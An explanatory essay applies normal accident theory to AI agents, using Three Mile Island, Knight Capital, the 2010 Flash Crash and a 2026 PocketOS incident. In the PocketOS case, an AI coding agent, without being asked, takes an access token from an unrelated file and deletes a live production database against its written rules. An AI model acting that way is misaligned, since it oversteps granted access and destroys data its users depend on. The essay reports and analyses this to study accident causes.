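# Speed, Interaction and Opacity as Causes of Accidents with AI Agents

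## What these accidents are, with two examples

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands on a computer, moving money or steering a vehicle. An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss people care about, such as a company losing its records or a car hitting a pedestrian. Some accidents with AI agents happen because automated systems act faster than people can correct them, affect one another in ways nobody planned, and leave the people in charge unable to see what is going on. Engineers ran into the same conditions in power stations and aircraft long before AI agents existed, and much of the vocabulary for describing these accidents comes from those fields.

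Safety engineers distinguish an accident from a hazard, which is a state of the system that leads to an accident if outside conditions are unfavourable. Worn brakes, for example, are a hazard even when the road is clear, and they cause an accident when a child runs in front of the car. Much safety work consists of looking for hazards because an engineer can repair the brakes but has very little control over the child.

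Most accidents happen because one part breaks and causes harm. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), called these component failure accidents. He distinguished them from system accidents, in which two or more failures, perhaps quite small, interact in a way that no designer or trainer foresaw. He also called system accidents "normal accidents". In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, Perrow explains that "normal" means the accident grows out of the system's own make-up, not that it happens often.

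For Perrow, an accident had to cause "reasonably substantial" damage that disrupted the larger system, according to a passage from his book quoted in OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021). He called trouble confined to a single part or unit an "incident". He also did not count most of the famous disasters of the 1980s as system accidents. He excluded Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle, the gas leak at Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because he thought people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each of them.

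Whether small failures grow into an accident depends a good deal on slack, meaning spare time, capacity or alternatives that let a system absorb a disturbance. A traveller with three hours between flights can absorb a late departure, but one with twenty minutes will miss the connection, lose the hotel booking and perhaps miss a meeting the next day.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

Perrow built his theory on one accident, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant had two loops of water. The primary loop ran through the reactor core under high pressure and carried heat to the secondary loop. There the heat boiled water into steam, which drove the turbine.

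In the early hours of 28 March 1979, a maintenance crew was clearing a clogged pipe at one of the filters that clean the water in the secondary loop. Some water, perhaps a cupful according to Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's book, had leaked into the air lines that operate the filters' valves. The leak probably made the valves close, and the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped. The same leak had occurred at least twice before. Kemeny (1979), who chaired the presidential commission that investigated the accident, called the event that started it "extremely small and unimportant" in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*.

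What followed took thirteen seconds:

- The turbine shut down within two seconds of the pumps stopping, and three emergency pumps started up. They pumped against closed valves, one on each of the two emergency lines. Workers had shut those valves for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them; investigators could not settle the point.
- With nothing carrying its heat away, the primary loop grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve at the top of the loop opened to let off steam, exactly as its designers intended.
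- At eight seconds the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. The radioactive material left in the fuel went on producing about 6 per cent of the earlier heat, which is still a great deal in a large reactor.
- At thirteen seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close. It stuck open, and cooling water began to drain out of the reactor.

The four people handling the emergency did not know that the valve was stuck, and two instruments misled them. One was a lamp on the control panel, wired to show whether the electric power that opened the valve was on. When the lamp showed that the power was off, the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The lamp correctly showed the command to the valve, not the valve's position, so the retellings that describe it as broken are wrong.

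The other misleading instrument was a water gauge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel had no gauge of its own because it was always full in normal operation and nobody had seen a need for one. Operators judged the water level over the core from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the primary loop. This normally works, but as pressure fell, water in the core flashed into steam, which pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water.

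The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since a full one makes the pressure hard to control. So about four and a half minutes into the accident, with the gauge rising, one of them shut off one of the two emergency pumps sending water into the reactor and throttled the other, which deprived the core of water it needed.

Eight minutes into the accident, somebody noticed the closed valves on the emergency lines, and an operator opened them. The closed valves turned out to have had no significant effect on the outcome, but they had distracted the crew when they had little attention to spare. Around a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes. One operator, Craig Faust, later told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

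The temperature of the pipe leading away from the relief valve could have shown the crew what was wrong. It reached 285°F, and a written procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But one of the valves there had had a slight, harmless leak for some time, so the crew was used to seeing that pipe run hot and did not recognize the warning.

The crew closed a backup valve and stopped the leak at 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. It is unclear why they did so. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to try. By the time they closed the valve, more than a third of the coolant had escaped and the top of the core was above the water. More than half of the core melted. The containment building held, and the NRC reports no detectable effect on anyone's health.

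Perrow counted four failures in the first thirteen seconds: the pumps that stopped, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the lamp. Three of them had happened before, and a competent crew could have dealt with any one of the four on its own. The President's Commission put more weight on the people, finding that wrong decisions by badly trained staff turned "what should have been a minor incident" into the accident. Perrow replied that the operators did what their training told them to do, and that the designers had not imagined steam producing a false reading. Both accounts trace the operators' mistakes to what others had taught them, but they disagree about how much better training could have achieved.

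### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow had written a paper on the plant's organisation for the commission. He published an early version of his argument as *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and the full theory three years later. He argued that a system with two particular properties is prone to accidents of this kind.

One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned and unfamiliar ways. Perrow says it rises when parts sit close together or share a common connection, when some parts do several jobs at once, when output from one stage feeds back into an earlier one, and when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect signs. For example, a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another saves fuel, but a fault in one process can then spread to the other. Perrow contrasts complex systems with linear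 ones, which can be very large but whose parts affect each other in the order anyone would expect.

The other property is tight coupling, which means there is so little slack between parts that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed, they come in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Tight coupling still mattered at Three Mile Island after the emergency stop. The chain reaction ended at eight seconds, but the core kept heating, and the crew could not pause it while they worked out what to do.

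The two properties vary independently, which gives four combinations, and Perrow had an example for each:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Loosely coupled** | An assembly line. A fault at one station is easy to understand, and the line can stop while someone fixes it. | A university. Departments and people affect each other in all sorts of odd ways, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can take back a bad decision. |
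| **Tightly coupled** | A dam. Anyone can understand a breach, yet nobody can keep it from bringing down the rest. | A nuclear plant. Failures combine in ways the operators cannot follow, and the process does not wait for them. |

In a loosely coupled system, people can often improvise a buffer, as when the university finds a substitute teacher nobody had planned for. In a tightly coupled system, a buffer exists only if a designer built it in beforehand. A system's position in the table can also change. Perrow notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules on separation and narrow air lanes put more room between aircraft. He still thought that some complex, tightly coupled systems would have accidents however hard people tried to prevent them. *Beyond Normal Accidents* calls this conclusion unnecessarily pessimistic.

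### A deleted database, 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings, payments and fleets. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. The next day PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway followed with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

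According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes, when it found that its login details did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk), though nobody had asked it to delete anything. In a file unrelated to the job, it found an access token, which works like a password for programs. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database.

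The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, staff at rental counters had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

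PocketOS got its data back, though early reports treated the loss as permanent. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with a machine-written summary, records "significant data loss". Within days, Crane relayed word from Railway's chief executive that the company had recovered the data, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS has all of it back. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen. The deletion still caused an outage and a weekend of emergency work, and for more than thirty hours Crane did not know whether anyone could retrieve three months of bookings.

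Several things had to be true at once for nine seconds to do this much:

- The token lay in a file that the agent could read.
- It gave access to everything in the account, deletion included. Crane and Railway disagree about the reason. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that were available, and concedes that the easiest route through the set-up screens produced one with more access than the work required.
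- Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately, with no confirmation step. Anyone deleting the same volume by hand, on Railway's website, would have had 48 hours to undo it.
- The backups shared a volume with the data they were supposed to protect.

The request would have failed if the token had been narrower. If the 48-hour delay had applied, Crane could have reversed it that afternoon. He could also have restored the data himself if recent backups had been stored elsewhere and he had had access to them. None of the actual arrangements looks absurd on its own. Ordinary automated scripts had relied for years on an interface that immediately carries out any request from a properly identified caller.

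Crane also asked the agent for its reasons. It listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. He calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause because the model generated it afterwards, in reply to an angry user. The firmer facts are that the agent sent the request and that its instructions at the time included written rules against destructive actions.

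Perrow would probably have called this a system accident, but with reservations. In his purest cases nobody did anything seriously wrong, and here a critic can point to the agent's unrequested deletion or to the backups stored beside the original. The failure also didn't baffle anyone for long. But the parts combined very much as he described, and, also as he described, the system had no buffers beyond any its designers had built in.

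The same pattern appears in less dramatic incidents. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows the failures of one working AI agent system over a period of months. After a week with five incidents, reviews found faults in things like a one-line registry entry and a default setting, although its operators had suspected that the system had become too complex. The system already had 4,286 tests covering its components, but such tests catch only the combinations that somebody thought of. A study of one system with one human operator cannot show how common such failures are, but it shows that an AI agent can fail this way even when no single part is hard to understand.

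### From reactors to AI agents

Perrow named software failures as a possible addition to his list of risky systems, but others applied his ideas more fully to automated systems, starting with weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) retold Three Mile Island for a defence audience and asked what would happen if a weapon that selects its own targets went wrong in a similar way. His measure was damage potential, the most harm a system can do before someone stops it or it runs out of means. A weapon that waits for a person's approval before each attack may hit one wrong target, while one that does not wait could keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Even if the two weapons fail equally often, the second can do more harm before the failure is corrected.

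Two years later, *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) extended the argument from weapons to AI in general. Maas, a legal scholar, held that many AI systems are complex and opaque, and that they are often more tightly coupled than a reactor because they act so fast. He allowed for exceptions, such as a court that uses an algorithm's score in sentencing but works slowly enough for someone to notice a mistake. He expected that extra time to disappear wherever competitors gain by being quicker, as in financial trading or war.

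In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on Perrow's chart. They judged it complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products at the time connected one model to another, and predicted that this would change. They also wrote that AI systems could not yet independently take up tasks they had not been designed for. For a language model connected to a car's controls, they recommended a confirmation screen requiring a person to approve each operation. The interface that the PocketOS agent used three years later had no confirmation step.

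All three works argue by analogy, showing that AI systems share traits with the systems Perrow studied. None of them measures how often those traits lead to accidents. *EAIR* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents working inside companies, still lists normal accidents among the older ideas that anticipated the risks it describes.

The argument rests mainly on three properties: speed, interaction and opacity. Speed concerns how much harm a system can do before people can notice and correct it. Interaction means that parts, working or broken, affect one another in ways nobody planned. Opacity means that the people responsible cannot see or understand what a system is doing, or why, in time to act. An accident need not involve all three equally. The crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to close one valve but did not know it was open. Crane understood what was wrong and alerted Railway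 within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken nine seconds.

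## Speed: acting faster than anyone can correct

A system is too fast when it does harm faster than people can notice the problem, understand it and stop it. Whether a system is too fast therefore depends on both the system and the people overseeing it. For example, a pipe that drips one litre an hour can ruin a cellar if nobody checks it for a month.

A rough formula expresses the relation:

damage ≈ rate of harm × (time to notice + time to understand + time to stop)

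Suppose a pump spills ten litres of oil a minute. If the crew takes five minutes to notice, ten to work out which pump is at fault and five to shut it off, they lose 200 litres. They cannot lose more than the tank holds, so its size determines the damage potential.

The formula is a rough simplification. Harm seldom builds up at a steady rate, and people sometimes stop a system before they understand the problem, in which case the time to understand does not count. But the formula helps show which delay caused the harm. At Three Mile Island, it was mostly the time taken to understand the problem. The PocketOS deletion finished before anyone could react, so shortening the three delays would not have reduced the harm. A rate limit, which caps how many actions a system may take in a given time, would not have helped either, because one large action did all the damage.

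This concern is decades old. In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a lecture in Chicago about machines that learn. One of his examples was a draughts program that could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of practice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common view that machines must stay under their makers' control because they can do only what their makers put into them. He thought people might in principle come to understand anything a machine does, but that this could happen long after the machine had finished. With a machine that handles data faster than its operators can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

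Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder. The patient's muscles may work well, but they send back no sense of position, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, an off switch is little use to an operator who cannot tell when to press it. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt after learning six months too late that the bottles are not selling. The factory does not need to be especially fast for this to happen. Wiener held that this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

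Wiener argued from principle, with no accident of this kind to cite. One happened 52 years later at a stockbroker in New Jersey.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, used a program called SMARS to send orders to the exchanges. SMARS split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, and should have stopped sending them once they had filled the parent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces what went wrong to a chain of small mistakes going back nine years.

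In 2003 Knight stopped using a function in SMARS called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was full, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code to them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

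When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the reused setting reached the eighth server and activated the old code. Without a working counter, the code kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million for each minute that SMARS kept trading, though the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could later close them.

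Knight should have noticed the fault before the market opened. Orders for pre-market trading had already run into it, and from 8:01 that morning an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Even so, senior people saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened.

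Staff took much longer to understand what was happening. The positions were collecting in an account that also held trades from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. The main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits for each account. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so its reports that morning were inaccurate.

Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers left SMARS trading in the market while they looked for the fault. Before they understood the cause, they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers had been handling orders correctly, but now they ran Power Peg as well, which increased the rate of harm.

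An automatic stop could have halted the orders before anyone understood what was wrong. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up, but had not connected it to any control that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about one second. Knight knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies. If a similar shutdown had stopped SMARS after even one minute, the loss would have been about $10 million by the formula.

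The SEC concluded that, without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". SMARS was fast on every other day too, so speed alone does not explain the accident. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first case under a rule on the risks of direct access to markets. SMARS was a conventional program that did no planning of its own, so the case is evidence about speed and missing controls but provides little evidence about AI models themselves.

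### Acting on old information

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million to a different error ten months earlier. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend test, and on Monday morning its system used that data to quote prices to the market. The SEC noted that Knight had no way to check whether its systems were relying on stale data.

Old information is a particular problem for a fast system. If the system acts again before its readings show the effect of its last action, it corrects the same error twice. Similarly, someone who turns up the heat in a slow shower, feels no change and turns it up again ends up with water that is too hot.

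A simple equation describes this:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here x is the size of the error and t counts decisions. Each decision removes a fraction k of the error as it stood d decisions ago. With d = 0 the information is fresh, and with d = 2 it is two decisions old. Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, studied equations of this type in population biology, where animal numbers can depend on conditions some generations back. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, gives the exact result and credits it to them and to a later proof. The error dies away only if k is above zero and below this limit:

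2cos(dπ/(2d+1))

The limit is 2 when d = 0, 1 when d = 1, and about 0.618 when d = 2, so each correction has to be smaller when the information is older. Because d counts decisions, a system that decides more often has a larger d even when its information is no older in seconds.

Suppose a company runs 100 more servers than it needs, and an AI agent switches servers on and off to match demand. The agent's readings are two seconds old, and each decision corrects 80 per cent of the surplus they show (k = 0.8). If it decides every two seconds, its readings are one decision old, the limit on k is 1, and the surplus settles at zero. If it decides every second, its readings are two decisions old, the limit is 0.618, and the surplus swings by larger and larger amounts. Negative numbers in the table mean too few servers.

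| Seconds elapsed | Surplus, deciding every two seconds | Surplus, deciding every second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | −60 |
| 4 | −60 | −156 |
| 6 | −76 | 4 |
| 8 | −28 | 215 |
| 10 | 33 | 109 |
| 12 | 55 | −233 |

In each of its first three decisions, the faster agent still sees the original surplus of 100 servers and switches off 80, so it has switched off 240 before it sees any effect. The slower agent also overshoots, but its swings shrink.

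An agent that decided only every three seconds would do better than both, because each reading would already include its previous correction. The surplus would fall from 100 to 20, then 4, then less than 1. Deciding every second can also work if the corrections are small enough. With k = 0.4, which is under the limit, the swings die out. The problem comes from combining frequent decisions, large corrections and old readings.

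Something similar happens with real agents that operate a desktop computer. These agents look at a screenshot, move the mouse or type, and then look again. The new screenshot usually takes two or three seconds to arrive. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, cut this to between 2 and 28 milliseconds to test whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would finish its tasks sooner. The time spent operating the computer fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the average task took longer, 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5. The old delay had unintentionally given programs time to respond, and the screenshots now arrived before the programs had finished. After choosing "Save As", for example, the agent received a screenshot with no dialog box, and looked again 5.8 seconds later.

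In that test the agent mostly lost time, because it waited or looked again. Acting again on what it had seen earlier could have been worse. The researchers also tested only one model at one setting, although they ran the comparison five times.

Agents can also fall behind events over longer periods. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long office tasks, sends agents new emails and chat messages while they work, some of which change what they should do. Missing such messages was a common failure among the models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An agent that reads its instructions once and then works quickly for an hour is relying on hour-old information, even if its screenshots are current.

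The equation leaves out other systems' reactions to the error, which may also change it. Automated traders reacted to one another in this way during the Flash Crash of 2010.

### How fast AI agents act now

AI agents take each step much more slowly than Knight's router, which made about 1,500 trades a second. A language model has to generate text before each action. In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort setting acted in about six bursts per task, roughly one every 15 seconds.

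But a single action can make many changes. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 human workers with four kinds of agent on 16 office tasks. The agents wrote programs to do nearly everything, even design work that people did by eye. A program runs at the speed of the computer, so it can alter thousands of records before the agent or anyone else looks at the result.

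The agents in that study took 88 per cent less time than the people, though their work was worse and they sometimes made up data. These agents are now more than a year old. Newer measurements point the same way on long tasks and show a smaller gap on short ones:

- On OSWorld, an older set of short desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra needed about 90 seconds per task and scored 90.8 per cent. People take about two minutes.
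- On the longer jobs in *OSWorld 2.0*, a skilled person needs about 1.6 hours. GPT-6 Astra at high effort took about 15 minutes and scored 75 per cent, counting partly finished work.

These comparisons are loose because they set the agent's average on some of the tasks against the human median on all of them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research group that tests AI models, reports that when agents succeed at software tasks, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they need fewer actions. But The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that, in METR's tests, agents tend to beat people on simple, cheap tasks and fall behind as the tasks get harder.

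In the damage formula, how much an agent does between human checks matters more than how soon it finishes. *Atria Dawn* (2026) measured something close to this for 22 people who used AI agents in developing the system of that name. On 7 August the median participant's agents took 11 actions for every human instruction, and by 4 September they took 28.5. If the team checked the work only when giving the next instruction, a mistake could continue for more than twice as many actions as it could four weeks earlier. But people can watch an agent without typing anything, and one team over four weeks is thin evidence of a trend.

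The speed figures also leave out the time people spend checking. When the human workers studied by Wang and colleagues handed whole tasks to AI tools, their work became 17.7 per cent slower, largely because they had to verify and debug the output.

### When speed prevents harm

Speed can prevent harm as well as cause it. A protective relay monitors an electric line and cuts the current within a fraction of a second of a short circuit, long before an engineer could reach a switch. Wiener illustrated his warning with a driver who hits a wall before he can brake. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 21 metres before touching the pedal. Cars now have automatic brakes for this situation.

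Both devices reduce the time to notice and the time to stop to almost nothing, and both work without identifying what caused the danger. This is possible because each device takes only one action, and engineers know beforehand what condition that action leaves the system in. False alarms can still do harm, such as when a relay blacks out a street for no reason or a car that brakes suddenly is hit from behind, but designers can estimate that harm in advance.

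Repairing a failed computer system is much more open-ended. Companies that run online services usually keep an engineer on call, and an alarm can wake that engineer at any hour. In August, Tane (2026) proposed in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that AI agents should answer the alarms first, fix what they can and wake a person only when they are stuck. He is building a company around the idea, but his argument is serious. Engineers set alarms to go off rarely because human attention is limited. An agent could run thousands of checks and investigate faint signs of trouble that people now ignore, so it would notice problems sooner.

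Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability on his blog Surfing Complexity, replied in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects some companies to do what Tane suggests and the agents to succeed in many cases. To do this, the agents will need permission to change live systems without asking. Eventually they will face a problem that is too hard for them. Tane assumes they will recognize this and call a person, but Hochstein worries that they will try to repair the system, fail, and make things worse before anyone joins in. The engineers would then have to deal with both the original fault and the agents' changes, possibly while the agents were still making more.

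In terms of the formula, agents would make people start responding later, raise the rate of harm and make the system harder to understand. Hochstein thinks the added difficulty follows from what makes agents useful, because a controller that can handle many different situations has to be complex, which makes its behavior harder to predict. His argument is a forecast, and he gives no figures for how often agents' repairs go wrong.

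People make this mistake too, as Knight's engineers did when they removed the good code from seven servers. A commenter on Hochstein's post brought up Knight and added that fast agents might sometimes save a system that human responders would lose. Whether unattended repair reduces harm overall therefore depends on how often the agents are wrong and how much worse a wrong repair makes things.

Companies that already use agents in this role mostly keep a person between the diagnosis and the repair. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes an agent that responds first when the systems for testing and releasing the company's code break down. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the quickest cases it identifies the cause within four minutes. The repair is usually a proposed change that an engineer reviews before it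 takes effect, though a separate agent can automatically widen or reverse the release of new features. Anthropic sells the product, and the article gives no comparable time for human engineers. Fourteen minutes may be quick for broken tests, but Knight, at its average rate of loss, would have lost more than $140 million in that time.

Research on automatic repair is similarly cautious. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and computer systems, discusses two studies in which models carried out repairs. Both took place in restricted test environments, and the survey finds that neither supports letting models work unattended across live systems. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) warns that an unchecked repair can do more damage than the original failure, and proposes testing each repair on a copy of the system first.

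*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) argues that models can already suggest plausible repairs, and that the hard part is deciding whether to act. Its method therefore lets the software gather more evidence, call a person or do nothing. Tane's advice on getting started is also milder than his headline. He tells teams to pick one noisy alarm, let an agent read the logs, and compare its conclusions with their own for two weeks.

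## Tight coupling and feedback between automated systems

People who call a system "complex" may mean any of four things, which a block of flats can illustrate. A block with 200 showers has many parts. If flushing a toilet makes the shower upstairs run hot, two of those parts have interacted in a way the plumber did not plan. If the water scalds the person in the shower before they can step out, the two parts are tightly coupled. If that person then opens the cold tap further, they take cold water from the neighbour's shower. The neighbour does the same, which creates a feedback loop in which each person's adjustment comes back as a change in their own water.

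Feedback does not depend on the other three. A savings account has few parts but still has feedback, because interest earns more interest. Feedback can also dampen a disturbance, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. The agent that switched off too many servers had a dampening loop, but old readings made the loop increase the error instead.

Perrow listed feedback among the things that make interactions complex. A feedback loop can also make a small disturbance grow without any further failure.

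### How many interactions matter

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples. Ten parts have 45 pairs and 120 triples, while 100 parts have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, too many for anyone to examine one by one.

Most pairs of parts never affect each other, though, and actual software failures are less alarming than the arithmetic suggests. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once before a program failed. They compared 329 error reports from a large NASA data system with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. No failure needed more than six conditions. Of 109 medical device recalls, all but three involved faults that one or two conditions could trigger.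 For the web server, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that a single value caused roughly 40 per cent of failures, and that three or fewer values accounted for almost 90 per cent.

NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn works, calls this the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* puts it as "All or nearly all failures involve only 1 to 6 factors". This makes testing far more practical than it would be if every combination had to be tried. A device with 20 settings, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations. But every test of the device tries 190 pairs of settings, and Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that covers all possible pairs of values in 180 tests. Covering every combination of values for any four settings takes perhaps 20,000 tests, which a computer can generate and run. The number of tests needed grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm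 of the number of settings.

Three Mile Island fits the rule quite well, since Perrow counted four failures there. But the rule has limits that matter for AI agents. The medical study began with 342 recalls and had to leave out most of them because the records lacked the detail needed to count the conditions. The messier failures may also have been the worst documented. The studies also looked at what makes one program fail, not at how separately owned systems disturb each other. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events.

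The two accidents that follow each involved only a few factors, as the rule would predict. But these factors caused harm only because of when they combined, so a test that combines them with the wrong timing will miss the failure.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices dropped 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and share trading. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints its summary.

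Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. Much of the trading took place in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion, which left the market with less slack to absorb selling.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials identified to the press as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

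The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding large positions for long. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. At 2:41 they began selling about 2,000 of these, and traded nearly 140,000 contracts in a few minutes. The fund's program set its selling rate according to trading volume, so the surge in trading made it sell faster.

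A volume target normally works as a safeguard. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a seller can offer more without moving the price. But on 6 May, much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves, which the official report calls a "hot-potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

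A small model shows how the loop works. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands p times before it reaches someone who keeps it. If s(t) is the number the program sells in minute t, then

s(t+1) = 0.09 × (10,000 + p·s(t))

If each contract changes hands once, the program's sales settle at about 990 a minute. If each changes hands six times, they settle at about 1,960. Above roughly 11 times, the program sells more every minute without settling. Engineers call the factor 0.09p the gain of the loop, and a loop runs away when its gain exceeds one. The numbers are invented and the model ignores price, but the example illustrates why nobody could have judged the program safe by reading its code, since the 9 per cent rule is the same in all three cases and only the other traders' behaviour differs.

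By 2:45:28, offers to buy E-minis had fallen below 1 per cent of their morning level. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard is meant to prevent a chain of automatic sell orders from pushing the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

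The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by the pause, so it sold more than half of its total afterward, while prices were recovering. The program's selling made prices fall when there were few buyers and the other programs were reselling what they had just bought, but a large sale was evidently not enough by itself.

A second crisis, in individual shares, began at about 2:45. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. This is a sensible precaution for any one firm, but many of the systems stopped at around the same time, and while staff were checking, a significant number of firms left the market altogether. Orders to sell at any price were then filled against "stub quotes", placeholder offers that no one expected to use, some as low as a penny. More than 20,000 trades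 went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening.

### The dispute over its causes

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides, for that day and the three days before it. They found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the fall as on the calmer days. A firm that checked its own trading program that afternoon would therefore have found it behaving normally.

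They also found that the intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts across all four days, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. High trading volume made the market look able to absorb enormous trades, but its actual buffer was small.

This study is not independent confirmation of the official account, because several of its authors had worked at or for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the official report relied partly on an early version of their paper.

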